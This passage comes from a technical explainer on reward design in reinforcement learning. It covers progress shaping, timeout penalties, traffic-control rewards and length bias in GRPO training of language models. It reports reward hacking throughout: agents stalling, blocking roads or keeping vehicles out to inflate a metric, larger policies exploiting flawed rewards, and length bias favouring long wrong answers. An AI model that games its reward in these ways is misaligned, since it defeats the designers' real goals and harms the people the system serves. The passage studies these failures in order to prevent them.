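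Potential-based shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward. By the theorem, if parking is the best policy before shaping, it's still the best policy afterwards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite the theorem but deliberately break its conditions, because at γ = 0.99 their energy reward could make standing still the best policy, and they wanted to change that. They reward each metre of progress towards the goal, subtract the same amount for each metre of retreat, and leave γ out of the shaping term.

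They set this reward at 2√(2.23 × 1.26), or about 3.35 per metre, which is exactly what a metre costs at the most economical speed. A pedestrian walking straight towards the goal at speed v then receives, per second,

−2.23 − 1.26v² + 3.35v ≈ −(√2.23 − √1.26 × v)²

This is zero at 1.33 metres per second and negative at any other speed, including standing still. Walking at that speed is best at every moment, so discounting no longer affects the choice.

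The researchers measured energy use plus a penalty for unfinished journeys, averaged over eight training runs per scenario. Across the five scenarios, this figure was between 450 and 463 without the reward for progress and between 67 and 108 with it.

A reward with a sound progress term can still fail because of its other terms. Some of the same researchers had earlier combined such a term with one for keeping to a preferred speed in any direction. They report that agents trained on this reward took longer routes to keep up that speed when they should have slowed down, and they compare this with the circling bicycle.

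### Paying for the level of progress or for its change

In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared a reward for the current level of progress with a reward for the change in progress. They trained a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters on tasks that involve a series of images. In one task, the model reads the text on each image and later has to say which image contained a given word. Each task has subgoals, including the final answer. A checking program counts a subgoal as complete when the model has recorded valid evidence for it and completed everything the subgoal depends on.

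The level of progress is roughly the share of subgoals completed. In the main version, the model receives the change in this level as its reward after each action and loses one subgoal's share for each error. In the comparison version, it receives the current level after each action, so it is rewarded repeatedly for the same completed subgoal. A third version has no reward for progress.

| Reward for progress | Full success, 500 tasks | Full success, 200 further tasks | Subgoals completed, 500 tasks |
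|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 22.6% | 12.0% | 49.4% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Change in level | 25.8% | 15.5% | 51.8% |

Full success requires completing every subgoal, including the answer. Rewarding the change rather than the level raised the full-success rate by 3.2 percentage points, or 16 tasks out of 500, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points. That interval comes from resampling the test tasks, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Rewarding the change also did better on the second set of tasks.

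Rewarding the level of progress also did slightly worse than giving no reward for progress, but the difference was only six tasks in 500. The model with no progress reward completed the largest share of subgoals, so the advantage of rewarding changes in progress is clearer for finishing tasks than for partial progress.

The stay-or-finish calculation predicts the direction of the main result. Suppose a task has five subgoals, the model has completed all but the answer, and it has ten actions left. Answering ends the episode. If the reward after each action is the fraction of subgoals completed, the model gets 1 for answering now, but 9 × 0.8 + 1 = 8.2 for waiting nine actions and answering on the last. If the reward is the increase in that fraction, the model gets 0.2 for the answer whenever it comes.

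Chen and colleagues prove a related result by comparing two particular runs. One completes everything except the answer at the first action and then does nothing, and the other progresses steadily and answers at the last action. With five subgoals and 32 actions, rewarding the level of progress at each action gives the first run a total of 25.6 and the second 16.5, while rewarding the change in progress gives them 0.8 and 1. The comparison somewhat overstates the incentive to leave the task unfinished, because the first run makes most of its progress at the first action.

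They also show that, without discounting, a progress reward is safe from loops only if it is a difference of potentials. Let F(x, y) be the reward for moving from level x to level y, and suppose the rewards around every loop add up to zero. Define h(x) as F(0, x). The loop from 0 to x and back gives F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 then gives F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), so h is the potential.

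Their reward doesn't meet the condition on terminal states, because the potential at the end is the share of the task completed, not zero. An unfinished run therefore keeps its partial credit, up to 0.8 with five subgoals. A correct answer adds 0.2 and an incorrect one loses 0.2, so if a model has one chance to answer, answering raises its expected return only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. To get an answer in every case, a designer would have to give the subgoal of answering correctly more weight or reduce the penalty for a wrong answer.

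### Runs that never finish

Early in training, most runs may reach the time limit without earning the bonus. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should treat a timeout as a truncation and count the estimated value of the state where the run stopped. Treating it as a true ending gives the same state contradictory targets. Suppose a state is worth 18 because the exit is close, and the time limit cuts off one in five runs there. If the algorithm treats those timeouts as endings, it averages four targets of 18 with one of 0 and estimates a value of about 14.4. The estimate also shifts whenever the agent's behaviour changes and makes timeouts there more or less frequent.

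The mistake can change which goal the agent pursues. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, staying put subtracts nothing, and every training run stops after three steps. When the agent treated the cut-off as an ending, it learned to head for the nearest goal, even if it had too little time to get there. When it treated the cut-off as a truncation instead, it learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the grid, although no run was long enough to cross it. It could learn this because each run started from a random cell, so some runs began next to the goal and the algorithm could pass the goal's value back from cell to cell. If every run starts far from the exit and none reaches it, the estimated value at the cut-off does not include the bonus.

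If the time limit is part of the task, the designer can penalize the agent for not finishing by then. In the 20-second episodes that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used, standing still throughout uses 44.6 joules per kilogram, while walking uses 3.35 per metre. Even without discounting, a pedestrian more than about 13 metres from its goal would therefore do better to stand still. The researchers could have made the limit more than twice as long as the walk, but that would have slowed training, so they instead tried two penalties for pedestrians who had not arrived.

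The first bases the penalty on walking the remaining distance at the most economical speed, which gives about 17 for a pedestrian 5 metres short of the goal. The second uses the pedestrian's own average speed towards the goal, with a minimum of 0.1 metres per second. For the same 5 metres, the penalty is about 25 at an average of 0.5 metres per second and about 112 at the minimum.

To test the penalties, the researchers continued training pedestrians that had already learned to reach their goals, this time on energy use and without the reward for progress. With no penalty for unfinished runs, the pedestrians soon stood still for the whole episode, whether or not they received a bonus for arriving. With the first penalty, they crept towards the goal and exploited the lenient penalty at the end. With the second, some still arrived, though fewer than before. Discounting probably made the first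 penalty even more lenient, since at γ = 0.99 a penalty 200 steps away has only 13 per cent of its full weight at the start. When the researchers turned discounting off, the pedestrians kept walking well with no bonus, penalty or progress reward.

The penalties mattered much less when the reward for progress was kept. With that reward, leaving out the penalty gave the best result in three of the five scenarios and a clearly worse result only where pedestrians had to squeeze through a narrow gap. A designer who already rewards progress properly may not need a penalty.

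Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, designed a penalty that depends on how many simulations the agent has already run. Their agent helps tune the design of physical systems, such as the position of an antenna, and decides at each step whether to run a computationally intensive simulation. Each simulation reduces its return by 1. A run ends when the design is good enough, or when the agent has run L simulations or taken 1,000 steps. Without a further penalty, an agent could get the best possible return, zero, by never running a simulation and never finishing the design.

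They therefore give an unfinished run a final penalty equal to the number of simulations it has left, plus 1. With a budget of 50, a run that times out after 12 simulations has already lost 12 and loses another 39, for a total of −51. Every unfinished run gets this total, which is 1 below the worst finished run's −50. Because they don't discount rewards, trying to finish is never worse than giving up, however small the chance of success.

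The same method solves the problem of the beginner that crashed in nine out of ten attempts. In that example, each step gave a reward of −1, finishing gave 20, the limit was 200 steps, and no fixed crash penalty made attempting the task the best choice. Suppose a crash instead gives −1 for each step remaining, plus a further −1, and a timeout adds −1. Crashing at once and standing still then both return −201, while an attempt returns 0.1 × (−30) + 0.9 × (−201), or about −184.

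This guarantee no longer holds with discounting, because a late failure then lowers the return less than an early one. At γ = 0.99, the beginner does better by standing still, which returns about −87, than by making an attempt, which returns about −146.

Giving all failures the same score also means that the agent learns little from failed runs about what to do differently, because a run that nearly succeeded scores the same as one that never started. The pedestrians' penalties do reward getting closer, but that is also why the pedestrians could gain by stopping short.

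Both designs make the time limit part of the task, so the agent needs to know how much time is left. Bakker and colleagues give their agent the number of steps taken and the number of simulations used. Without that information, the agent can't distinguish a state just before the cut-off from one with plenty of time left, and the penalty lowers the estimated value of both.

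## Choosing what to reward in a whole road network

Step penalties and completion bonuses correct the reward of an agent that can choose when its episode ends. Many traffic systems have a single controller that directs several vehicles, or a set of traffic lights, for the whole run. Such a controller can't collect more reward by prolonging a run, because every run has the same number of steps. But it may still be able to raise its reward in ways that make traffic worse, and exit incentives for individual vehicles don't prevent this.

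### Raising average speed by keeping vehicles out

Cui and colleagues trained a central controller of this kind on the same highway merge where their separately rewarded cars had stopped. The controller received the speeds and gaps of up to five AVs and set their accelerations. They compared three rewards: the average speed of all vehicles on the road, the outflow, and a reward from Flow, a software library for traffic experiments. The Flow reward increases as vehicles' speeds approach a desired speed and decreases when AVs follow too closely.

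The first three columns of figures below are their results, and the last three are estimates calculated from them.

| Controller's reward | Outflow (vehicles/hour) | Inflow (vehicles/hour) | Average speed (m/s) | Vehicles on the road | Vehicles waiting outside | Average speed, counting those outside (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 1,558 | 1,725 | 7.3 | 44 | 66 | 2.9 |
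| Average speed | 1,379 | 1,408 | 19.3 | 14 | 110 | 2.2 |
| Flow | 1,725 | 1,769 | 19.0 | 18 | 60 | 4.4 |
| Outflow | 1,804 | 1,865 | 16.2 | 22 | 47 | 5.2 |

The controller rewarded for average speed produced the fastest traffic, but 11 per cent fewer vehicles got through than with human drivers. The simulator adds a vehicle only when there is room at the entrance. An AV that slows down just after entering therefore keeps later vehicles out and gives the vehicles ahead of it more space to speed up. The average includes only vehicles already in the simulation, so those kept out don't lower it.

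The simulation is set to send 2,200 vehicles an hour, but only 1,408 entered under the average-speed reward. If the rest wait to enter, about 220 are outside by the end of a 1,000-second run, or 110 on average over the run. Only about 14 vehicles are on the road at any time (the flow per second multiplied by the time it takes to drive 700 metres). Counting the 110 as standing still reduces the average speed from 19.3 to about 2.2 metres per second, which is worse than with human drivers. Ranking the four cases by these estimated speeds gives the same order as ranking them by outflow.

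Average speed is a reasonable measure on a closed ring, where the vehicles stay the same and none can be kept out. Cui and colleagues note that if vehicles entered an open road at a constant rate, average speed, outflow and average delay would all rank policies the same way. Average speed becomes unreliable when the controller can influence how many vehicles enter.

The Flow reward also doesn't count vehicles outside the network, yet training with it raised outflow to 11 per cent above the level with human drivers. Training does not always produce an agent that exploits a flaw in its reward, so a good result on one road with one training method is weak evidence that the reward is safe on other roads or with other methods.

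### A roundabout with one entrance blocked

A speed reward very similar to Flow's did go wrong at a roundabout. Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation to Scaled City*, trained two AVs, each leading a group of simulated human drivers. One group of four vehicles arrived from the west and one of three from the north, timed so that they would get in each other's way. With n vehicles in the simulation, speeds vᵢ and a top speed V of 15 metres per second, the main part of the reward was

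1 − √((v₁ − V)² + … + (vₙ − V)²) / (V√n)

This term is 1 when every vehicle drives at top speed and 0 when every vehicle stands still. When it was the only term in the reward, the policy learned to block one of the two entrances so that traffic from the other could go extremely fast.

Suppose the western AV stops at the entrance with its three followers stuck outside the simulation, while the three northern vehicles drive at top speed. The formula counts four vehicles, one of them stopped, and gives 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. If it also counted the three followers, four of seven vehicles would be stopped, and the reward would fall to about 0.24.

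The formula favours equal speeds over a mixture of high and low ones. Two vehicles at 7.5 metres per second score 0.5, while one at 15 and one at rest score 0.29. Jang and colleagues write that it favours a mixture, which they wanted because it would encourage vehicles to travel in groups. One stopped vehicle among four lowers the score by 0.5, compared with 0.25 under a plain average, but blocking the entrance was still worthwhile.

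They corrected this by subtracting 1.5 for every vehicle at a complete stop and a further 1 for every vehicle moving at 0.3 metres per second or less, including stopped ones. Each stopped vehicle therefore lowers the reward by 2.5 per step, and since the speed term never exceeds 1, the reward is negative whenever any vehicle is stopped. In simulation, the western AV learned to slow down and let the northern group merge smoothly, much as a traffic light on a ramp would.

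These penalties discourage one way of blocking the road, but they still don't count the vehicles waiting to enter. An AV that creeps forward at 0.4 metres per second avoids both penalties and takes 25 seconds to cover 10 metres. The penalties also apply to a vehicle that has a good reason to stop, such as giving way. Subtracting from the reward for each vehicle held back at the entrance would be more direct.

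Jang and colleagues then tested their policies in a 1:25 scale model city, with seven small vehicles lined up outside the roundabout. The same seven drove in every trial, so the AVs couldn't improve the figures by keeping other vehicles out. The better of the two policies cut the average travel time from 15.7 to 14.8 seconds and the longest from 24.0 to 18.7. But average speed also fell, from 0.26 to 0.23 metres per second, so a designer who judged by speed would have rejected the policy.

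This can happen if the policy makes trip times more equal. For example, if two vehicles cover 100 metres in 10 and 30 seconds, their average time is 20 seconds and their average speed is 6.7 metres per second. If both take 19 seconds instead, the average time falls to 19 seconds, but the average speed also falls, to 5.3 metres per second. However, the measured differences are small and come from three trials with the learned policy and one without it.

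### Outnumbered vehicles

A stopped vehicle can also be inside the simulation and fully counted, yet have little effect on the average. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied a merge where autonomous vehicles on a ramp had to join a highway full of simulated human drivers. The goal was a short average commute without harsh acceleration, but in one version they rewarded average velocity instead of commute time.

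They trained policies of many sizes on this reward. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped on the ramp, so the highway vehicles no longer had to make room. Average velocity rose because the highway vehicles greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but the people in the AVs were stuck, which made the average commute much longer.

For example, suppose 20 highway cars and one ramp car each have 600 metres to drive. If the ramp car merges, all 21 average 20 metres per second and take 30 seconds. If it waits on the ramp for five minutes, the others can drive at 22 metres per second. The average speed rises to about 21 metres per second, but the average trip time also rises to about 40 seconds.

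Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three classes, which they illustrate with traffic:

| Class | How the reward differs from the goal | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It has the right components in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for acceleration |
| Ontological | It uses a different quantity to represent the same idea | Average velocity instead of commute time |
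| Scope | It measures the right thing over too small an area or time | Velocity on highways only, which pushes congestion onto local streets |

The average-speed reward on Cui and colleagues' highway has two of these faults. It uses speed to represent the amount of traffic served, and it covers only the vehicles already on the road. Replacing speed with travel time would correct the first fault but leave the second.

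Four of the nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tested were for traffic. Three of these lowered performance on the true goal, each suddenly as the agents' neural networks grew: penalizing lane changes too little, replacing commute time with velocity, and measuring velocity only near the merge. The fourth, penalizing acceleration too little, did no harm. In the other environments, which included a video game and simulated medical and public-health decisions, two of the five rewards lowered true performance, one of them suddenly.

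They acknowledge that size is only a rough stand-in for ability, so they also varied how precisely a traffic policy could set its acceleration. When they kept the neural network the same size, policies with finer control earned about the same faulty reward but did worse on the true goal. A designer who tests a reward with a small neural network and coarse controls may therefore see no problem until a more capable policy is used. The same concern applies to the exit bonus of 20 on the highway.

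An agent can exploit a faulty reward even when that reward correlates positively with the true goal. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy they checked and found exploitation even where the correlation was strongly positive. Average velocity in the merge task was the only faulty reward with a negative correlation.

### From travel time to completed trips

Many traffic engineers want to minimise *total travel time*, the sum of all travellers' trip times. Measuring it directly requires knowing how many vehicles are on every road, so a controller often receives a reward for completed trips instead. *Real-time system optimal traffic routing under uncertainties* (Ke, Zou and colleagues, 2024) derives this reward for a system that assigns drivers to routes. *Demonstration-guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Ramp Metering and Perimeter Control* (Hu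 and Ma, 2023) derives it for controllers that limit how many vehicles enter a freeway or a congested district.

Divide the run into T intervals of equal length η, and let n_t be the number of vehicles travelling at the end of interval t. Total travel time is then about

η × (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_T)

The vehicles travelling at any time are those that were there at the start (N₀), plus all that have set out since (A_t), minus all that have finished (D_t):

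n_t = N₀ + A_t − D_t

If the controller can't influence when people set out, N₀ and A_t are fixed, so minimising total travel time is the same as maximising D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T.

Here D_t is a running total. Both papers, however, reward the number of vehicles that finish within each interval, F_t. Since D_t is the sum of F₁ to F_t, the quantity to maximise is

D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T = T·F₁ + (T − 1)·F₂ + … + 1·F_T

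A trip finished in the first interval counts T times, and one finished in the last interval counts once. Adding up F_t without these weights gives only the number of trips finished by the end of the run.

Suppose ten vehicles are on the road, nobody else sets out, and the run has five intervals. The unweighted sum is 10 whether all ten finish in the first interval or all in the last, although in the second case they spend 40 more vehicle-intervals on the road. The reward that gave the maze robot 1 for escaping at any time has the same flaw. Every policy that clears a morning rush before the run ends gets the same return, however long the drivers waited.

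Discounting largely repairs this. With a discount factor γ below 1 and a long run, a vehicle that finishes in interval s adds to the running total from then on, and those additions are worth

γˢ + γˢ⁺¹ + γˢ⁺² + … = γˢ/(1 − γ)

This is the discounted reward for one completed trip, multiplied by a constant, so maximising discounted completed trips is exactly equivalent to minimising discounted travel time. Ke and colleagues set γ to 1 in their derivation, the one value where this equivalence fails. A designer who doesn't want to discount can count vehicles at the same exits and reward each interval with the running total D_t.

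The shortcut seems to have done little harm on the smallest network Ke and colleagues tested, which has two routes. When demand was fairly predictable, a standard learning algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) reduced total travel time from 17,335 to 9,782. The best policy they could calculate without knowing the exact demand in advance reached 9,451.

Hu and Ma describe the step from travel time to completed trips as an approximation. They add that a controller can maximise the trips completed in the current interval, although this may not minimise total travel time. For example, letting everyone into a city centre might complete 10 trips now but cause a jam that allows only 5 in each later interval. Holding some drivers back might allow 8 in every interval. Over five intervals, the first choice completes 30 trips and the second 40. A controller that learns from later rewards as well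 as the current one can avoid this mistake.

The derivation also depends on which vehicles A_t counts as having set out. If it includes only those that have entered the network, the controller can reduce n_t by keeping vehicles out. On Cui and colleagues' highway, about 14 vehicles were on the road at a time under the average-speed reward and 22 under the outflow reward, so the worse controller would have scored better on travel time measured only on the road. Including the vehicles outside brings the totals to about 124 and 69, which reverses the order. A reward for completed trips avoids this problem because it doesn't contain A_t.

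### Outflow on a longer road

Cui and colleagues found that outflow worked well as a reward on the 700-metre merge but badly on a model of Interstate 696 in Michigan, simplified to a single lane with one ramp. In this model, vehicles drive 3.1 kilometres to the merge and another 5.1 kilometres to the end, and hundreds are on the road at once.

A controller that could direct up to 30 AVs, trained from scratch to maximise outflow, achieved an outflow of only 367 vehicles an hour, compared with 937 for human drivers. Inflow also fell, from 2,185 vehicles an hour to 562.

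Because the road is long, the reward gives the controller no reason to let vehicles in during the second half of a run. At the human drivers' average speed of 16.3 metres per second, the trip takes about 505 seconds and each run lasts 1,000, so a vehicle that enters in the second half can't normally leave before the end. On the short merge, a trip takes 43 seconds at the speed reached under the outflow reward, so the problem affects only the last 4 per cent of the run.

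But the controller did badly even on the reward it was trained to maximize. Blocking the entrance only in the second half would have lowered inflow without lowering outflow much. Under this policy, less than half as many vehicles got out as with human drivers. This points to a problem with the training, which Cui and colleagues say is hard here for three reasons. The number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of AVs, most of the vehicles counted in the reward are far from the merge and barely affected by the controller's actions there, and an action affects outflow only after a long delay.

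Controlling only the AVs in a window around the merge and letting the rest drive like humans gave better results. A controller trained inside this window reached 1,013 vehicles an hour. One trained on the short merge and moved to the highway without further training reached 1,017, about 9 per cent more than human drivers. The difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant. With the Flow reward, the same two methods gave 923 and 928, slightly below human drivers, so the choice of reward changed throughput by about 10 per cent once training worked.

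The failed controller also produced the highest average speed of all those tested on this highway, 19.6 metres per second, although it let out the fewest vehicles. Ranking the controllers by speed would therefore have put it first.

### Who can be made to wait

*Delay* is the difference between a trip's actual duration and its duration on an empty road. For a fixed set of trips on fixed routes, the durations on an empty road don't depend on the controller, so minimising total delay is the same as minimising total travel time. *Queue length* is the number of vehicles standing in line. Sensors at a junction can measure it more easily than delay.

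| Measure | What it leaves uncounted | Who can be made to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Vehicles outside the network and the number of trips served | Anyone at the entrance, and small groups whose stopping speeds up a larger one |
| Outflow | When during the run a trip finishes, and trips still under way at the end | Drivers too far from the exit to leave before the run ends |
| Total or average delay | Time before entry, unless the clock starts when the driver wants to set out | Drivers whose waiting saves others more time in total |
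| Queue length | How long each driver has waited, and slow traffic that isn't queuing | The same few drivers, for as long as their line stays short |
| Total travel time | Time before entry, as with delay, and how the time is shared out | As with delay |

Measuring delay from the moment a driver wants to set out protects drivers waiting at the entrance, but it doesn't protect small groups of drivers, because a sum or an average treats ten minutes lost by one driver the same as one minute lost by each of ten. This may be acceptable if different drivers lose out each day, but less so if it is always the drivers on the same side street.

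### Traffic lights and side streets

A traffic light can let some drivers go only by making others wait. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2024), in *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles*, trained a controller for a simulated junction between a four-lane main street and a two-lane side street. The simulation had 1,440 vehicles an hour going straight on along the main street and 275 along the side street. For this traffic, a change that saves each main-street driver 2 seconds and delays each side-street driver by 10 seconds removes 2,880 seconds of delay an hour and adds 2,750. Average delay therefore falls, although the side-street drivers are worse off.

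Discounting can make this worse. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 at each step for every waiting vehicle, and γ = 0.99. Leaving one driver waiting forever then adds a total discounted penalty of only 100. If giving that driver a green light would add more than 100 to the main street's discounted penalty, the best policy never does it. On most side streets, more vehicles would arrive and increase the penalty for ignoring them, but a driver in a rarely used turning lane could wait a very long time. If the reward instead subtracts the number of steps each driver has waited so far, the penalty for leaving one driver waiting forever is γ/(1 − γ)², or 9,900.

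Kwesiga and colleagues used the negative of average delay as the basic reward. They subtracted a large number when the queue in any side-street lane passed a threshold, and another when the controller ended a green light while a long queue remained in the lanes it served. Adding these penalties made training converge much faster but barely changed the final model. This makes sense, because average delay already includes the delay of side-street drivers. The penalties mostly steered the controller away from very bad behaviour early in training.

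A separate rule limited how long any green light could last, after which the controller had to choose a different one of the four phases. The controller could still avoid ever giving the side street a green by alternating between the main street's straight-ahead and left-turn phases, so the reward still has to give it a reason to serve the side street.

In tests, side-street drivers had shorter delays than under an ordinary controller that responds to waiting vehicles. The drivers who did worse were those turning left from the main street, who made up about 10 per cent of the traffic on their approach. The side-street penalty didn't cover them. Kwesiga and colleagues suggest that changing the constraints in the reward could reduce this effect.

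They also trained a second controller, which takes over when a bus comes within 800 feet of the junction. Its basic reward is the negative of the bus's delay, and the same two penalties apply. The penalties matter far more here because nothing else in the reward represents other drivers. Their size and thresholds determine how much the controller will delay side-street traffic to help a bus. A fixed penalty also gives the controller no reason to keep an overlong queue from growing, since the penalty is the same for a queue just over the threshold as for one twice as long. A penalty that increased with each extra vehicle would give it a reason.

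The second controller cut bus travel time by about 21 per cent at a junction running close to capacity, but side-street delays rose slightly in the five minutes after each bus arrived. Using it only for buses helps to limit this harm, since a bus came about every 15 minutes and the general controller ran the junction the rest of the time. Kwesiga and colleagues point out that most earlier studies trained one controller for all traffic and simulated unusually frequent buses, in some cases up to 60 an hour. They warn that such a controller may penalise other drivers unnecessarily when buses are rare.

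Kwesiga, Vishnoi and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Transit Signal Priority into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, extended the method to two junctions 1,600 feet apart. They based each junction's reward on average delay, with similar penalties, and trained the two general controllers on the mean of the two rewards. Bus controllers trained separately reduced bus delay by 22 per cent, and a pair trained together reduced it by 27 per cent. In both cases, delay rose slightly for most side-street movements. Taking the mean of the two rewards gives the junctions equal weight, however many vehicles use each. Traffic volumes were the same at both junctions, but in a larger network this would give each driver at a quiet junction more influence than each driver at a busy one.

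### Rewards for choosing routes

With routing, a reward can be accurate for each driver and still produce a bad result for everyone. Suppose 100 drivers can take either a back road, which always takes 50 minutes, or a highway, where the travel time in minutes is half the number of drivers on it. If each driver's reward is the negative of their own travel time, drivers keep choosing the highway until it is no faster than the back road, which happens when all 100 are on it and the trip takes 50 minutes. Traffic researchers call this a *user equilibrium*, because nobody can save time by switching alone.

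Total travel time is lowest when 50 drivers take each road. The highway then takes 25 minutes and the back road still takes 50, for an average of 37.5. A reward based on *marginal cost* produces this split by penalizing each driver for their own travel time plus the time they add to everyone else's. With n drivers on the highway, each spends n/2 minutes and adds half a minute to each of the other drivers' trips, which totals roughly another n/2. The penalty is therefore about n minutes, which equals the back road's 50 minutes when n is 50.

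Nobody in this example is worse off than before, but the drivers on the back road could halve their trip by switching. Such an assignment is hard to maintain if drivers can ignore it. A marginal-cost reward also requires estimating how much each vehicle slows the others, usually with a traffic model.

A selfish reward doesn't always cause this conflict. On Cui and colleagues' highway, the cars that were penalized only for their own travel time had no choice of route, and by leaving quickly they also cleared the way for the vehicles behind.

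Ke and colleagues used marginal costs in a method that works out routes in advance from a traffic model and average demand. They compared it with two standard learning algorithms, SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which were rewarded for completed trips. They also tested a combination that learns from experience but stays close to the model's choices. On a network of 18 road links, where the model's speeds and capacities were 10 to 20 per cent off, the average results over 100 test runs were:

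| Method | Total travel time | Change from no control |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 117,541 | – |
| PPO | 128,814 | +9.6% |
| SAC | 116,072 | −1.2% |
| Model with marginal costs | 113,351 | −3.6% |
| Combination, best setting | 112,381 | −4.4% |

Drivers did worse on average with PPO's routes than with routes they chose themselves. PPO's training had not settled after 2,000 episodes, and SAC did better with the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain the failure. Ke and colleagues also compared the worst tenth of runs under each method with the worst tenth under no control, because a road authority may be unable to tolerate even one very bad day. By that measure SAC was harmful too, adding 2,125 to total travel time, while the combination's best setting on average saved 3,882.

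## Stopping and length in language-model training

A language model, like the car on the highway, ends its own episode. It writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the usual reinforcement-learning terms. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. The episode ends at the end token or at a maximum length. The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, and then often depends only on whether the answer is correct. The discount factor is commonly 1.

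As with the maze robot's +1 for escaping, the return doesn't depend on how long the task takes. An agent that books a flight and then looks up the booking five more times gets the same return as one that stops after booking. Because extra text and tool calls don't themselves change the reward, training favours any amount of extra work that makes a correct answer even slightly more likely. If 10,000 more tokens raise the chance of a correct answer from 80 to 81 per cent, the expected return rises by 0.01.

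Discounting would favour shorter correct answers, but if a wrong answer scores −1, it can also favour longer wrong ones. At γ = 0.9999, the penalty for a wrong answer that ends after 10,000 tokens shrinks from 1 to 0.37, so a model that expects to be wrong gains by prolonging its answer. A common training formula has a similar effect without discounting.

### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

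The formula is part of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used method for training models to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's *advantage*. Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative advantage.

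The original version averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the answers, so it divides each answer's advantage by its length. Suppose a group has four answers, two right and two wrong:

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 500 | +1 | +0.0020 |
| Right, long | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 500 | −1 | −0.0020 |
| Wrong, long | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

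The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the effect is the same as scoring the answer by its advantage divided by its length. This favors short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones, because a wrong answer four times as long gets only a quarter of the penalty.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* while studying how to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose answers grew steadily longer during training. They argue that the formula may be partly responsible for this growth, which many researchers took as a sign of better reasoning. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by each answer's own length.

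They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. As the reward rose, answers grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On test questions, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar difference in length.

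The reward was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the answers get right. Removing it could affect length too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Still, wrong answers got shorter, as expected from the length argument.

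Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't contain it. They guess that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every text fills a context of fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless.

### How much the bias matters

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same account of the bias. It also reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. This suggests that the wrong answers cause the lengthening, although learning from mistakes might lengthen outputs for reasons other than the bias.

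*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect on GRPO as fairly small, because the contributions of right and wrong answers in a training step generally balance. In the table above, the pushes on the two short answers cancel, as do those on the two long ones. The paper reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that compares and limits changes to whole answers instead of single tokens.

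The cancellation applies to average length when right and wrong answers are equally long. A model could still lengthen only the answers that are going wrong, since the text so far is part of the state and may indicate which ones those are. This would fit the result with Dr. GRPO, where the clearest change on test questions was in the wrong answers.

Another proposed correction averages over all the tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that this makes the balance between right and wrong answers depend on their lengths. If half the answers are wrong and they are twice as long as the right ones, they get twice the total weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, points out that long answers then contribute more to the update. This should lengthen the model's answers if the long ones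 are mostly right, and shorten them if the long ones are mostly wrong.

Part of this disagreement is over the word "bias". Liu and colleagues derive their formula from the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which small changes to the model raise it fastest. A long answer contributes more terms to that gradient because it has more tokens. This extra weight follows from maximising the expected reward, though Huang and colleagues treat it as a distortion.

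An unbiased update can still be noisy. *VL Norm* (2025) agrees that Dr. GRPO follows the gradient at any answer length, but proves, under two assumptions, that GRPO's updates are no noisier relative to their size than those of either alternative. A designer may therefore accept some length bias to make training steadier.

Huang and colleagues compared the formulas by accuracy, training two models on two sets of maths problems. Averaging within each answer gave higher final accuracy in three of the four cases, by 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points, while averaging over all tokens gave higher peak accuracy in three of the four. Their own method, which averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, had the highest final accuracy in three cases and the highest peak in two. The differences are small, and they don't show which formula makes wrong answers longer. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought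 Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right and wrong answers and found the same performance trends with and without the length correction.

### Penalties for long answers

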